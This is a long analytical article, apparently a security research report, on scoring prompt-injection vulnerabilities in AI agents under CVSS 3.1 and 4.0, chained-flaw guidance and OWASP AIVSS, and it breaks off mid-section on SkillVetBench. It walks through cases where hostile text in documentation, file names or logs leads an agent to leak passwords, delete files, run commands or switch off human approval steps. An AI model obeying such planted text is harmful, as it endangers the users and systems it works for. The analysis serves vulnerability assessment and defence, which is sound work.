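Context7 supplies coding agents with documentation for software libraries through an MCP server. An attacker could add hostile text to Context7's custom instructions feature, and a developer's agent would receive it during a routine request for documentation. The agent might then send out passwords or delete files. As with Vikunja, the attacker needs an account, a user has to be working with the agent, and the named product only delivers the text.

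VulnCheck nevertheless recorded no damage to Context7 and High damage of all three kinds to other systems. Context7's version 3.1 score is 9.0, compared with Vikunja's 3.7. Vikunja's record cites no exploit, but the security company Noma had published one for Context7. This may be one reason for the difference, since a published exploit would give an analyst more confidence in the outcome.

Context7's two scores are also far apart, at 9.0 in version 3.1 and 6.4 in version 4.0. The next table shows how the score changes if an analyst changes only where the vector records the damage.

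| Where the analyst records the High damage | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In Context7 itself | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| In the connected agents and their machines | 9.0 | 6.4 |

Recording the damage in another system instead of the vulnerable one raises the score by 1.0 in CVSS version 3.1 but lowers it by 2.2 in version 4.0. Under version 4.0, a vulnerability in a pure carrier therefore rates Medium if the CNA correctly uses the subsequent-system metrics, but High if it wrongly records the damage in the carrier. A company that fixes every vulnerability scored 7.0 or higher would fix Context7 promptly under version 3.1 but might leave it unfixed under version 4.0.

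### Other scores that depend on one or two choices

Windsurf and Eclipse Theia are programs for writing code, and in both an attacker could hide instructions in a file name. The attack is described the same way in both version 4.0 vectors. Tenable, the CNA for Windsurf, rated all three kinds of damage Low, for a score of 4.6, while the Eclipse Foundation rated them all High for Theia, for a score of 8.4. Theia's record includes an explanation of how the attacker could steal data or run commands, whereas the only result given in Windsurf's is that the program would follow the instructions. The difference in scores may therefore reflect how far each researcher pursued the attack more than what each agent could do.

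The score for DeepSeek-Reasonix is harder to defend. VulDB, the CNA, rated every type of impact Low, but the CVE record cites the researcher's report, which has "command execution" in its file name.

Two of the Strands flaws, one affecting the tool that runs Python code and the other the shell tool, let a crafted prompt switch off the step in which a person approves the agent's action. Under CVSS 4.0, the Python flaw scores 9.2 and the shell flaw 7.5. Their vectors differ only in user interaction, which is None for the Python flaw and Active for the shell flaw. Under CVSS 3.1, the shell flaw has the higher score, an 8.8 from NIST, which rated its attack complexity Low. Amazon scored the Python flaw 8.1 and rated its complexity High.

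Identical vectors can also hide differences. VulnCheck gave LangAlpha and Vibe-Trading the same values, although LangAlpha's commands ran inside a sandbox and Vibe-Trading's ran as root. Full control of either a sandbox or a machine can count as High damage to the vulnerable system.

CISA's labels help only a little in deciding which ratings are right. In 20 of the 23 records with a label, either "total" goes with High harm to both confidentiality and integrity, or "partial" goes with no High harm. As with OpenClaw, CISA may have relied on the CNA's vector. Salesforce supplied no scores for its four flaws, so CISA provided both the vector and the label. For the two code injection flaws, it chose "total" but rated confidentiality and integrity Low and availability None. It is difficult to see how an attacker could gain full control yet do only slight harm.

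### How often scorers disagree about ordinary flaws

Inconsistent scoring also occurs outside AI. NVD compares its own analysts' choices with those of each CNA. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) covers 40 of GitHub's CVE records as of 28 June. Each record has eight metrics, and NVD agreed with GitHub on 262 of the 320 values, or 81.9%. That puts GitHub at "Contributor", the middle of NVD's three levels. According to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, every CNA should aim for the top level, "Provider", which requires 95% agreement.

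An agreement rate of 82% sounds high, but the two scorers agreed on the whole vector for only three of the 40 flaws. The 58 disagreements fall unevenly across the metrics:

| Metric | Disagreements | Values compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | 0 | 40 |
| Attack complexity | 19 | 40 |
| Privileges required | 8 | 40 |
| User interaction | 5 | 40 |
| Scope | 10 | 40 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 16 | 120 |

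Attack complexity and scope, the two metrics with the highest rates of disagreement, are also the hardest to score when an AI system reads the text. GitHub rated complexity High for 23 flaws, and NVD kept that value for only four. NVD's usual reason for choosing Low was that its analyst had found no race condition, no need for secrets specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. Those criteria don't cover the possibility that a model will refuse an instruction. NVD moved seven scope values from Changed to Unchanged and three from Unchanged to Changed.

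Most disagreements between scorers moved the score by much less than the gap of about five points between Vikunja and Vibe-Trading, but one came close. For CVE-2026-48776, GitHub's values give 4.2 and NVD's give 9.1. Since two scorers can differ this much on the same flaw, a similar gap between two different prompt-injection flaws doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

The sample may include more serious or contested cases than usual, because it consists of records that NIST still checked in June after it stopped routinely rescoring flaws in April.

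In eight of the 16 disagreements over damage, NVD said it raised the value to High because the description listed no limit on the harm. If its analysts read the phrase "run commands" in Vikunja's prompt-injection record the same way and also lowered the complexity, the flaw would score 8.0. NVD no longer rescores records routinely, so the current score of 3.7 will probably stand.

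## Scoring the chain of flaws instead of each flaw

Most CVE records describe one flaw in one product, but the attack on the customer portal works only if the portal writes a stranger's sentence into its log and an agent obeys that sentence. FIRST's guidance on chained flaws lets an analyst score each step separately and then give the whole attack its own score.

### FIRST's example of a chain

FIRST asks the analyst to list each flaw with its own score. The analyst then writes one more vector for the whole attack, using "the least-restrictive Exploitability metrics" and the most severe impact values, and publishes that vector's score beside the others.

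The user guide's example combines two flaws. Flaw A lets somebody with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Flaw B lets a stranger run code on the machine over a network, but a local user has to help and the damage is slight. In chain C, the stranger gets in through B and then uses A.

| | Attack vector | Privileges required | User interaction | Damage to the vulnerable system | CVSS 4.0 |
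| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw A | Local | Low | None | C, I, A: High | 8.5 |
| Flaw B | Network | None | Passive | C, I, A: Low | 5.3 |
| Chain C | Network | None | Passive | C, I, A: High | 8.7 |

All three vectors also have Low attack complexity, no attack requirements and no harm to other systems. FIRST prints the score for A's vector elsewhere in the guide, and the version 4.0 calculator gives the other two. A company that saw only the separate scores might put off fixing B because it rates Medium. When the two are chained, though, B gives strangers the control that A alone would give only to insiders.

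User interaction is Passive in C, although A needs none. If "least restrictive" meant taking the less restrictive of the two flaws' values for each metric, C would have a value of None here and score 9.3. FIRST kept B's exploitability values together, which makes sense because the attacker can't reach A without exploiting B first. A's requirements, local access and an account, no longer count because exploiting B meets them. The example doesn't cover a second flaw with a requirement that the first doesn't meet, which is the usual situation with AI agents.

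FIRST describes chaining as guidance and "not a formal metric". Nobody has to calculate a chained score, and a vector string has no notation to show that a score is chained. The CVE record format lets a CNA state which scenario a score applies to. In MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), the record for the email assistant EmailGPT, both scores have the scenario "GENERAL". A CNA could use this field to label a chained score, but software that reads only one number from each record would probably miss the label.

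Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told a forum in July 2026 that CVE information should better capture exploit paths and the relationships between flaws, according to the CVE Program's notes (2026). The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

### The portal's log and an agent with a shell

Suppose the portal's log flaw only slightly damages the log's integrity. The agent's own flaw is that it runs any command its model produces without asking anyone. The agent reads the log from disk, so this flaw's attack vector is Local under FIRST's rule for a program that opens a downloaded document. The next table gives the version 4.0 values and scores. All three vectors also have SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, meaning no harm to other systems.

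| | Damage to the vulnerable system | Attack | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log flaw | VC:N/VI:L/VA:N | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | 6.9 |
| Agent flaw | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | 8.6 |
| Chain | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | 9.3 |

The same choices in version 3.1, with unchanged scope, give 5.3, 8.4 and 9.8.

The chain scores higher than the portal's vendor could get by scoring the whole attack as a single flaw. If the vendor scores a single flaw, the agent is a subsequent system, and a vector with VI:L for the portal and SC:H/SI:H/SA:H for the agent scores 7.9, which is High. In the chain, the agent also has a flaw, so it counts as a vulnerable system. The damage is then recorded under metrics that version 4.0 weights more heavily, which raises the rating for the same attack to Critical. FIRST's example has both flaws on one machine, so it doesn't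 show where an analyst should record the damage when the flaws are in different systems.

The chained score also depends on which of the agent's own requirements the log flaw meets. It puts the text on the agent's machine, so the stranger no longer needs local access. But if an engineer has to ask the agent to read the log, as with OpenClaw's log flaw, the stranger can't cause that request through the portal. Copying the first flaw's exploitability values, as FIRST did, would leave the chain at 9.3. Setting user interaction to Passive to reflect the unmet requirement would be more accurate, and gives 8.7.

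If the analyst also accounts for the possibility that the model may refuse, rating attack complexity as High lowers the chain's version 3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.1. In version 4.0, rating attack requirements as Present lowers the chain's score only from 9.3 to 9.2.

### Naming a class when the agent's flaw has no CVE

An analyst often can't list the agent's flaw because it has no CVE number. The only defect the agent's maker could correct may be that the model sometimes follows instructions in the data it reads.

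NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends leaving models out of the CVE list. It proposes two tests: the model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help people fix it. NVIDIA concludes that attacks on models almost always fail both tests, because whole families of attack work against models in general. The main exception is a model with a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, since that affects identifiable files. NVIDIA thinks other records should name the application or framework around the model.

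When a flaw in the chain has no record, FIRST lets the analyst instead name a class of flaw that attackers often combine with the one in the advisory, or describe the conditions the attack needs. The analyst may also give a machine-readable list of CVE or CWE numbers for flaws that are known or very likely to be part of the chain. FIRST allows classes because they warn users without pointing attackers to new opportunities.

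CWE-1427, the entry for unsafe prompt construction, could fill the gap. MITRE already describes some of its examples as chains. In one, prompt injection leads to CWE-918, in which a server fetches an address of the attacker's choosing. In another, it leads to CWE-94, in which the attacker's code runs. The portal's advisory could use the same approach:

| Step | Identifier | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
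| The portal writes unfiltered text to its log | The portal's CVE number | 6.9 |
| An AI agent with a shell reads the log and obeys the text | CWE-1427 | 8.6, assumed |
| Both steps together | None | 9.3, if such an agent reads the log |

Customers would learn much more from this than from a 6.9 alone. Those without an agent could ignore the last two rows, and those with one would know what to check.

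But a class has no score of its own. The 8.6 comes from the analyst's assumption that the agent has a shell and runs commands unasked. If the agent could only write summaries, the second and third scores would be much lower. The analyst still has to guess what the agent can do, although a chained advisory puts that guess on a separate line. The guess may also go out of date. MITRE advises developers to run each prompt-injection test several times because models behave unpredictably, and to test again whenever they change the model. The portal's vendor won't know when a customer changes the model.

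CWE-1427 is also an imperfect label because, according to MITRE's mapping note, indirect injection may have a different root cause. If the agent's main fault is that it runs commands without approval, an authorisation weakness would be a better label.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Whether the second step deserves a CVE number depends partly on what counts as a vulnerability. Some people regard prompt injection as a general weakness rather than a vulnerability in any one product. They argue that every current model is open to it, so a CVE record would give nobody anything to fix.

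Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, makes a related argument from experience as a bug bounty hunter. Prompt injection is usually the means of delivery, and the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the misled model do. Thacker puts the share of such cases at about 95%, which is an impression and not a count. The examples concern an assistant that summarises a user's email and receives a message with hidden instructions:

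| What the assistant does | How its maker could prevent this |
| --- | --- |
| Displays an image from the attacker's site, with the user's data in the image's address | Load images only from trusted sites, or ask the user first |
| Emails the summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve outgoing messages |
| Opens a web address that contains the user's data | Block web requests, ask the user first, or open only addresses the user supplied |

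Each of these flaws is a missing safeguard in a named product, and an analyst could score it like any other. Thacker complains that some bounty programmes reject reports of such flaws as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even though the flaws need different fixes.

Thacker makes an exception for a case that resembles the portal. An AI system reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker plants text that makes it overlook a real threat. Blocking the system's tools would not help, because the damage is the missing alert. A person could check every decision, but then the company would gain little from using the AI system. In such cases Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability. The same would be true of the AI system that reads the portal's data if it could only write a summary. An agent with a shell would be easier to fix, because its maker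 could require approval for each command.

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied the next day that a danger remains a vulnerability even if nobody can remove it, just as the Pope is vulnerable when walking through a crowd even though the job requires it. Miessler also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's text as part of a command. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and it results from the same confusion of data with instructions. Miessler worries that people who accept this confusion as unavoidable will stop looking for better designs, but agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

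NVIDIA uses SQL injection to argue the opposite, that the application should get the CVE rather than the model. In SQL injection, the database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passes it unchecked queries. NVIDIA considers the model comparable to the database.

David C argues that the comparison has a limit in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the query and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such division, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. One proposal is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it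 is reading. An agent reading the portal's log would then have only a stranger's privileges and could not use the shell.

The same article offers a way to choose damage values for the second step. David C treats the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An analyst can work this out from a list of the tools, without predicting what the model will do.

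NVIDIA and Thacker are right that a CVE for a model's general openness to injection would help nobody, but that doesn't justify leaving the surrounding product unscored. Vibe-Trading's tools passed commands to a shell without approval, and Microsoft's Azure DevOps server left out a marker that it used elsewhere. Both are specific omissions that the products' makers could correct.

Chaining doesn't work when the agent has no flaw of its own. If an owner deliberately gives an agent a shell and lets it run commands without approval, the maker can say that the agent works as intended. The analyst then has no second vulnerability to chain with the portal's log flaw, even though the stranger can still gain control of the server. The analyst can describe the agent as a condition of the attack, as FIRST allows, but has no score to list for it.

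### Attack paths through a medical assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score longer paths, starting from a system's design instead of a list of known flaws. Their example is a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It can retrieve health records and use outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

The researchers drew an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, leaking health records and blocking access to those records. Each tree has the goal at the top and the ways to reach it below. Each way is divided into preconditions and an attack that becomes possible once they hold. Defences are attached to the steps they make harder.

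For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a real CVE that resembled it and used that record's version 3.1 exploitability values. They combined the steps as follows:

```
Alternative steps   E = the highest value, because the attacker picks the easiest
Steps all needed    E = the lowest value, because the hardest one sets the limit
Whole path          E = the lower of the precondition and attack values
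```

They then apply the usual version 3.1 formula, adding impact only once, at the goal, to avoid counting the same damage repeatedly on a path with many steps. Scope is always Unchanged, which excludes harm outside the assistant's own security domain. The attack step also takes its complexity from the preconditions. It is Low if most of them are Low, and High otherwise.

In the prompt-injection path, the attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model. The tree gives five ways to do this:

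| Way in | Exploitability |
| --- | --- |
| Take over a user's machine | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal a session or programming key | 2.07 |

The highest value is 3.89, and four of the five have Low complexity. The attacker then injects instructions, either directly or through an outside source. EmailGPT's CVE represents direct injection, and a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, represents indirect injection. Both have an exploitability of 3.89, so the whole path does too. Interfering with treatment counts as High harm to integrity only, which adds 3.60 and brings the score to 7.5.

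Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the score with defences in place:

| Defences | Precondition value | Attack value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie sessions to approved machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 |
| Make all five ways in harder | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 |
| Filter and mark the text given to the model | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Make all five ways in harder and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

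The method distinguishes between defences better than between attacks. Of the 15 paths across the three trees, 13 score 7.5. The researchers attribute this to their choice of attacks, most of which work over a network without an account or a user's help, and to the single High impact at each goal. They recommend looking at where the difficulty lies in each path and how much a defence lowers the path's score. But they also present path scoring as a remedy for a problem Bahar and Wazan found earlier, that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models, and the tied base scores show much the same problem.

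The tree is also a poor fit for an attack through a log. It places indirect injection behind the same five ways in, although a stranger who writes to a log needs none of them. If the log were added as a sixth way in, with an exploitability of 3.89, securing the other five should not make the stranger's attack any harder. Under the study's rules, however, securing them would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.9. Three of the six ways in would then have High complexity, and the researchers treat a tie as High, so the attack through the log would also be scored as harder.

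Their rule for combining steps also gives different results from FIRST's. The next table applies both rules to the portal and to the agent with a shell, using version 3.1 with full damage and unchanged scope.

| How the analyst combines the two steps | Agent reads the log unprompted | An engineer must ask it to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the first flaw's exploitability, as in FIRST's example | 9.8 | 9.8 |
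| Use the lower exploitability, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Drop only the requirements that the first flaw satisfies | 9.8 | 8.8 |

Taking the lower value reduces the score because the attack needs local access, even though the log flaw has already placed the text on the machine. Taking the first flaw's values leaves out the engineer. The third method avoids both mistakes, but the analyst has to know how the two systems connect.

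### How far the stand-in CVEs can be trusted

The 7.5 for prompt injection rests on the EmailGPT and LangChain records, and scorers or suppliers dispute important parts of both.

Synopsys, the CNA for EmailGPT, set the attack vector to Adjacent, and its version 3.1 score is 6.5. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) reproduces NVD's vector, which has Network access and a score of 9.1. Nagaraja and Bahsi's values match NVD's. Synopsys's own two vectors are also inconsistent. The attacker needs no account in the version 3.1 vector but needs one in the version 4.0 vector, which scores 8.5. The version 4.0 vector also has High harm to other systems, whereas the version 3.1 vector has unchanged scope.

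The LangChain flaw involves a component that connects an AI application to Gmail. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), an attacker could run code by sending a crafted email. The record is tagged "disputed" because the supplier blames code that a user wrote without following LangChain's security practices. CISA classified the flaw as CWE-94, code injection, and scored it 9.8 on the day the record appeared.

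The dispute matters less because the study uses only the exploitability values and sets the damage itself. But the exploitability values are uncertain too. CISA recorded no user interaction, which is right if the application processes mail automatically but doubtful if it waits for the user to ask. Requiring interaction would lower the exploitability of indirect injection to 2.84, and Synopsys's Adjacent value gives the same figure for direct injection. Making both changes would give the path a score of 6.5 and lower its rating from High to Medium. Making only one would leave the score unchanged, because the attacker could still choose the easier form of injection.

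Neither vector includes how often a model obeys hidden instructions, so a medical assistant with a resistant model would get the same 3.89 as one with a model that most attacks succeed against. The study represents better filtering as High complexity, but the researchers assumed this effect rather than measuring it.

The stand-ins are good enough to compare defences early in a design, before there is a working system to test. Even then, the designers should check whether changing one or two values changes the ranking. The stand-ins are too weak to support a published severity score for a particular assistant, which should be based on that assistant's tools and permissions and on repeated attacks on the model it uses. In a companion study from 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi rank similar attack trees by likelihood and impact instead. OWASP's draft AIVSS adds agent-specific factors to a CVSS score.

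## Adding the agent to the score: OWASP AIVSS and similar schemes

A chained score still comes entirely from CVSS, which has no metric for an agent's memory, its tools or how freely it can act. Several groups have proposed scores that rate these directly, including OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) and the agent score that SkillVetBench, a project at the University of Texas at El Paso, reports next to the CVSS score.

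### A 2024 study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) made an early argument for such schemes in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft and training data poisoning. They used CVSS and three other schemes: DREAD, which rates factors such as damage and reproducibility; OWASP's older Risk Rating, which combines likelihood and impact; and SSVC, which uses a decision tree.

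The researchers expected manual scoring to take months or even years, so they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI each rate every factor. They averaged the three ratings, rounded the result and checked the models' reasoning.

The researchers then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For DREAD and the OWASP rating they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value. Scores varied little, and they concluded that many existing factors, especially those with a fixed set of values as in CVSS, are poorly suited to such attacks.

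The evidence for the raters is mixed. The researchers tested the models on nine older CVEs that people had already scored. The models reproduced the whole CVSS vector for seven of the nine, but all the SSVC values for only one. The CVSS result may partly reflect memorization, since those scores had been public for years. Averaging the three raters' scores and rounding also removes some of the variation the study was meant to detect.

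The choice of attacks may matter more. They came from research papers, and when an attack is described without a product, raters have little information about which tools the model has or what data it can reach, so they are likely to assign similar damage values. The prompt-injection records in the CVE list do name products, and their CVSS version 4.0 scores range from 2.1 to 9.2.

The study is now mostly of historical interest, because its raters are from 2024 and it mainly covers attacks on models without tools. But others have since built the kind of metrics it recommended. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for sorting AI systems into risk tiers, also criticizes CVSS for lacking AI-specific modifiers. OWASP published version 0.5 of AIVSS the same year.

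### How AIVSS 0.8 works

The latest version of OWASP AIVSS appears to be 0.8, which project leader Huang (2026) dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Its main idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more severe. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool but is worse in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor.

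The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP does not accept version 3.1 scores, so 11 of the 25 CWE-1427 records compared earlier would need a new score first. The analyst then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
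| Tools | None, or read-only | Some writing, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud or database control |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Uses plain language to answer questions | Plain language drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
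| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example by tool | Takes on roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed setup | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

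The factors feed into this formula:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

OWASP AIVSS adds an uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), to the CVSS score. The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The result is rounded to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP argues that turning a demonstration into a real attack takes very little work for agents, because a prompt injection is often only one sentence and other AI systems can turn a description into an exploit.

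The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. An analyst should use 1.00 unless somebody has shown that the safeguards work.

In version 0.5, OWASP had simply averaged two scores:

```
AIVSS 0.5 = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier
```

The new version replaces the average with an uplift, applies the threat multiplier only to that uplift and adds the mitigation factor. It also lowers the multiplier for a flaw with no known exploit from the suggested 0.91 in version 0.5 to 0.50. Nine factors carry over with minor name changes, and reliance on plain language replaces goal-driven planning.

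### The portal's log with two different readers

The portal's log flaw scores 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 if the analyst counts only the damage to the log. Suppose one customer has a summariser without tools read the log, and another uses an agent with a shell and stored credentials. Both run the same model and receive the same sentence from the stranger. These are plausible factor values:

| Factor | Summariser | Agent with a shell |
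| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **2.5** | **8.0** |

The agent gets 1 for persistence because OWASP chose that value in its own example of an agent that kept administrator credentials from an earlier session. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the scores are:

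```
Summariser:  uplift = 3.1 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.75    AIVSS = 7.7 (High)
Agent:       uplift = 3.1 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 2.41    AIVSS = 9.3 (Critical)
```

The scores are in the right order, but 7.7 seems too high for a program that can do nothing worse than write a misleading summary. Without a mitigation, an AIVSS score can't be lower than the CVSS score, so the flaw would score 6.9 even if the reader had 0 for every factor.

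The default multiplier also assumes an exploit that nobody has demonstrated against this portal. With a multiplier of 0.50, the summariser scores 7.3 and the agent 8.1, so both are rated High and the difference falls to less than a point.

The agent's score may rise again if the analyst follows OWASP's advice that the subsequent-system metrics in CVSS should reflect everything the compromised agent can reach. Rating the harm in those metrics as High raises the CVSS score to 7.9 and the AIVSS score to 9.5. The analyst has then counted the shell twice, once as damage and once as a tool. The summariser's score stays at 7.7 even if the analyst records Low harm to its integrity.

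### Whether the score describes a flaw or an agent

Version 0.5 described the factor sum as a standalone rating of the agent's architecture. In version 0.8, the analyst scores the factors again for each flaw, and OWASP's examples mostly count only abilities that matter to the attack. In the example of a compromised software library, the agent scores 0 for language because the attack works through code, even though such an agent may well take instructions in plain language.

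That makes sense, but it leaves more to the analyst's judgement. In another example, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant that has no tools. OWASP scores the assistant 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. The published definition gives that value to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. If the value were 0, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.3, and the rating from High to Medium.

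OWASP also treats the agent as the main problem in its advice on repairs. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent and warns that patching the flaw alone will not materially reduce the AIVSS risk. This is only partly true for the portal. Taking away the agent's shell is a better defence than filtering the log, but if the portal stopped logging user names altogether, the stranger could not reach the agent, however powerful it was.

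An AIVSS score therefore describes a flaw and an agent together, and the portal's vendor knows only the flaw. OWASP expects assessors to know the agent's goals, memory, tools and data flows in detail, and it gives the agent's developers a part in the scoring. The vendor has never seen the agent, so it can calculate only a range, from 6.9 if every factor is 0 to 9.9 if every factor is 1. It could assume a bad but reasonable agent, though it already faced that same guess with CVSS.

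The vendor would do better to publish the 6.9 score and let customers add the factors for the AI systems that read their data. OpenClaw's maintainers could fill in more of the factors, but not those that depend on each owner's choice of model and tools.

### Equal weights without data

Each factor counts for a tenth of the sum, but OWASP offers no data showing that they matter equally. For the portal's flaw, lowering one factor from 1 to 0 takes about 0.3 off the score. If the agent's owner required a person to approve every command, autonomy would drop to 0 and the score would fall from 9.3 to 9.0, which is still Critical. Deleting the agent's long-term memory would lower the score by the same amount, though it would do much less to stop the stranger's script.

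The analyst could instead count the approval step as a strong mitigation, which gives 6.2. Counting it in both places gives 6.0. One safeguard can therefore produce a score of 9.0, 6.2 or 6.0, depending on where the analyst enters it.

OWASP calls the mitigation factor of 0.67 a provisional value agreed among the framework's designers, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. The main evidence it offers for the scheme as a whole is a December 2025 survey in which respondents ranked ten kinds of agent risk. OWASP calls this external validation, but the respondents were contributors to the project.

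The scheme also doesn't match the survey results well. Contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions near the top, close behind failures of access control, but the scored example for manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. OWASP concluded from the answers that people judge a risk's severity mainly by the agent's autonomy, the limits of its authority and its connections to real systems. That would be a reason to weight those factors more heavily than the others.

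### What happens at the extremes

The formula is easier to test in another form. Without a mitigation, it is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

```
w     = (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS = 10 × w + CVSS × (1 − w)
```

For the agent with a shell, *w* is about 0.78, so the flaw itself contributes only 22% of the weight. With the default multiplier, every flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 scores at least 7.3. OWASP's example of an agent that directs other agents has a sum of 9.5, so every flaw in it would score at least 9.2 and be rated Critical, even one with a CVSS score of 0.1.

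OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall in all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The document says amplification can significantly reshuffle the ranking, but before rounding, only two neighbouring examples swap places. Mansour Bahar and Wazan objected that existing scores varied too little between attacks, and in these examples the AIVSS scores vary even less than the CVSS scores.

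Adding the agent to the score with AIVSS reduces some of the inconsistency in CNAs' scores. VulnCheck gave flaws in two carriers, Vikunja and Context7, CVSS 4.0 scores of 2.1 and 6.4. With a coding agent whose factor sum is 8, AIVSS raises these to 8.2 and 9.2, which narrows the gap from 4.3 points to 1.0. But it would narrow the gap just as much between two flaws that really did differ in severity.

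The mitigation factor distorts scores in the other direction. It multiplies the whole result, so it can push the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor". With strong safeguards, no score can exceed 6.7, so no flaw can reach High. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4, and strong safeguards would lower its AIVSS score to 6.6.

The averaging in version 0.5 caused a different problem. It gave a score of about 4.9 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 10.0 in a program with no agent abilities. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, applied version 0.5 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9. The result was 6.3, or 6.7 if several agents could use the same payment authorisation at once. With the same factor sums, version 0.8 would give 9.3 and 9.4. Switching versions would therefore move the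 flaw from Medium to Critical without any change to the protocol.

The older formula, however, separates the portal's two readers better. With equivalent factor values, it gives the summariser 4.3 and the agent 7.2. OWASP stopped serious flaws from scoring too low, but removed much of the gap between the scores for harmless and dangerous readers.

### SkillVetBench and the risk of agent add-ons

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, score skills, which are add-ons that give an agent a new ability. A skill usually consists of written instructions and sometimes scripts, and people share thousands of them on marketplaces such as ClawHub. A language model acts as the judge. It reads each skill without running it, then assigns a CVSS 4.0 vector, a verdict and values from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

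| Dimension | 0 | 3 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) | No free text affects what the skill does | Unchecked text goes straight into its instructions | 2 |
| Data gravity (DG) | Public data | Health records, private keys or login secrets | 1.5 |
| Action irreversibility (AI) | Only reads | Deletes, sends or pays permanently | 1.5 |
| Blast radius (BR) | One user's own resources | Outside systems or third parties | 2 |
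| Chain amplification (CA) | No extra danger with other skills | Helps an attacker spread, steal data or stay hidden | 2 |

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) combines them on a scale from 0 to 10:

```
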